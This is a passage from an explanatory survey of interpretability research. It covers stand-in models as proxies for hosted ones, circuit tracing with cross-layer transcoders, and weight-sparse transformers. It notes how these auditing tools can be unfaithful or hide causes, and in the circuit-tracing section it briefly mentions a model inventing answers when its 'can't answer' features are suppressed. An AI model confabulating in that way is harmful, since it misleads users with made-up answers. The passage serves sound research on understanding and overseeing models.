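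| Mechanistic | Internal responses to the same inputs or deletions | Internals | Internals |
| Cross-level | The stand-in's internal responses with the original's attributions | Internals | Output probabilities |

Each is a squared correlation, so it does not measure the share of matching answers. If one model's log-odds were always 4 higher than the other's, prediction fidelity would be 1, even though the two models would give different answers whenever the lower log-odds were between −4 and 0.

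The mechanistic measures come from splitting an attribution into parts. Before it answers, a language model has turned the prompt into a long list of numbers, z, and the log-odds are a weighted sum of these numbers with weights v. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, then

attribution = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × cos(Δz, v)

Because the length of v is fixed for a given model and task, the attribution depends on how far the deletion moves z and whether it moves z in a direction that affects the answer. Chlenski and colleagues compared these two quantities between models, along with attention, the weights that determine how much information a model takes from each part of the text.

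They tested eleven models, which make 55 pairs. They ran Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 themselves, so they could examine those models' internals. They used three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through online services. They could not include the Claude or GPT-5 models because these give users no output probabilities. The table shows median results on BoolQ.

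| Measure | 10 pairs of inspectable models | 30 pairs of one inspectable and one hosted model | All 55 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | .650 | .669 | .718 |
| Attribution fidelity | .399 | .404 | .451 |
| Average attention | .904 | – | – |
| Size of internal change | .843 | – | – |
| Direction of internal change | .201 | – | – |
| Stand-in's average attention, predicting the other model's attributions | .005 | .001 | .002 |

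Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity for every pair on BoolQ and for 360 of the 385 comparisons across all tasks. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to .168. They conclude that models giving the same answer often do so for different reasons.

#### How much of the agreement is about the right answer

That conclusion depends partly on mixing questions whose right answer is "true" with questions whose right answer is "false". Suppose two models' log-odds average 5 on the first kind and −5 on the second, and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the two kinds are equally common, prediction fidelity is .74, even though the models have nothing in common except that both are usually right.

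Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for questions whose right answer was "true" and those whose right answer was "false". Median prediction fidelity fell to .498 for the "true" questions and .407 for the "false" ones, while attribution fidelity stayed at about .43 for both. On questions that both models answered correctly, prediction fidelity was about .2 within each group, and attribution fidelity was higher, at .51 to .56. Like error consistency, this check separates the agreement that comes from both models being right from any further agreement between them.

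Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity is .94, so the models with the most similar outputs also tend to respond most similarly to deletions. But an analyst can't infer from a high prediction fidelity how high the attribution fidelity is.

Random variation in the hosted models' outputs doesn't explain the low attribution fidelity, since five repeat runs showed that even the noisiest pair could have reached .913. Some of the agreement doesn't depend on what the sentences mean. For example, deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave. Shuffling attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers still left a fidelity of .175. For passage sentences alone, shuffling left only .017, compared with .404 before shuffling, so the passage figure is better evidence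 of agreement about the content.

#### Agreement inside the models

Similarity in the models' outputs poorly predicted similarity in their internals, which in turn poorly predicted similarity in their attributions. The smallest Qwen model had low prediction fidelity with every other model, yet it attended to the same parts of the text as the larger Qwen models. Attention was similar across all the inspectable models but gave almost no indication of whether a sentence pushed another model towards "true" or "false".

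Some of the internal agreement is also trivial. Deleting an instruction such as "respond only with 'true' or 'false'" changes z greatly in every model. This largely accounts for the .843 agreement on the size of internal changes, since agreement is still .681 after shuffling among segments with the same role and position. For passage sentences, agreement is .599. The size of a stand-in's internal change is useful there because it explains 42.5% of the variation in how strongly a deletion affects another model's answer, regardless of direction.

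Chlenski and colleagues tested a different kind of change by rewriting the general instructions for a harder task, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. The new instructions made the models' outputs more similar, raising average prediction fidelity from .385 to .480. But the resulting changes in log-odds agreed even less between models, with an average squared correlation of only .092.

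#### When the stand-in can be trusted

A stand-in that works poorly on average may still work well on some questions. To find such questions, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly any one sentence in the passage supported Qwen's answer, which an analyst can calculate without access to GPT-4o. The sentence that mattered most to Qwen's answer also mattered most to GPT-4o's on 82% of questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, choosing a sentence at random would have identified the one that mattered most to GPT-4o on 29% of questions, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified it on 63%.

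Qwen's confidence could not replace this ranking. On the questions where Qwen was most confident, the typical match with the hosted models was 57%, slightly below the 61% on the rest. A model can be confident without relying on a single sentence, especially when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something.

The method is weakest for explaining mistakes, which are often what an auditor most wants to understand. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the most important sentence matched on only 40–49% of the top third of questions. If both gave the same wrong answer, it matched on 66–80%. With only two possible answers, an auditor can at least recognise the first situation, because the two models disagree. (Chlenski and colleagues disclose that a language model wrote most of the appendices containing this case study and the robustness checks, and that people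 checked and edited them.)

### Replacing parts of a network

The simpler models in earlier sections learn to reproduce a network's final answers. Researchers can instead replace some of the network's internal components with more readable ones, which can also learn to match the original's intermediate results.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses distillation to explain language models. These models have a standard design that alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. The researchers trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs. It contains millions of units called features, but a penalty in training keeps nearly all of them inactive at any one time. This makes each active feature more likely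 to correspond to something a person can name, such as "in an acronym".

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token (a word or part of a word). It reproduced the MLP outputs with an average error of 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

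Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs creates a full replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. This test is demanding because there are many possible tokens and the researchers excluded those that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. They also used only tokens that the original predicted correctly, so the test doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

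Because errors grow from layer to layer, the researchers usually work with a local replacement model, built for a single prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds the transcoder's reconstruction error back at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs. It also keeps the attention patterns fixed. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

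The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials. Removing the less important parts typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

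#### Tests of the replacement

To check a graph, the researchers suppressed a feature in the original model and saw whether other features changed as the graph predicted. The predicted and actual influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. These tests support the broad outline of a graph better than its details.

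Since the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, it can't show why the model attends to one word and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

The error corrections can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node for the garbled words was an error correction, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when a feature's inactivity explains the output. For instance, the model may invent an answer because something has suppressed its "can't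 answer" features.

The transcoder may also reach the right result through different steps from the model's. A feature in one layer can contribute directly to all later layers, so the transcoder can compress several steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues found this for a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of features repeatedly reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version omitted. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reproduced the problem in a small logical model whose true steps were known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones, and common penalties for using too many features encouraged this. The post's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

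### Sparse networks and bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a whole network easier to trace. In an ordinary (dense) language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. The researchers trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

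They compared the sparse models with dense ones on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activity. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a comparable dense model.

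The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than its success on the original task, because the researchers predicted a failure that they had not built the circuit to reproduce. The result for dense models suggests that they may use a similar method, but different methods could fail on the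 same inputs.

To explain a particular dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with "bridges". Before each attention layer and each MLP, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's form, and another converts it back. Training has three aims besides predicting text well:

- The bridges should accurately convert each model's activity into the other's.
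- If a calculation starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one, the final output should match that of the dense model alone.
- The same should hold for a calculation that starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

Requiring that the two networks can be switched midway is stricter than ordinary distillation. Two networks could give the same answers through unrelated intermediate steps, but a switch would then usually fail. A successful switch still does not prove that every step is the same, because the bridges between the networks are trained to make the switch work.

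Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary. The 16-fold reduction is for sparse models that they trained independently, so it doesn't measure how closely a bridged model matches its dense original. They explained three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Some of the parts they examined kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* follows up by using a language model to test whether individual weights can be understood across the full range of training text.

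Size is another obstacle. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the smallest model in Chlenski and colleagues' comparison has about 500 million weights.
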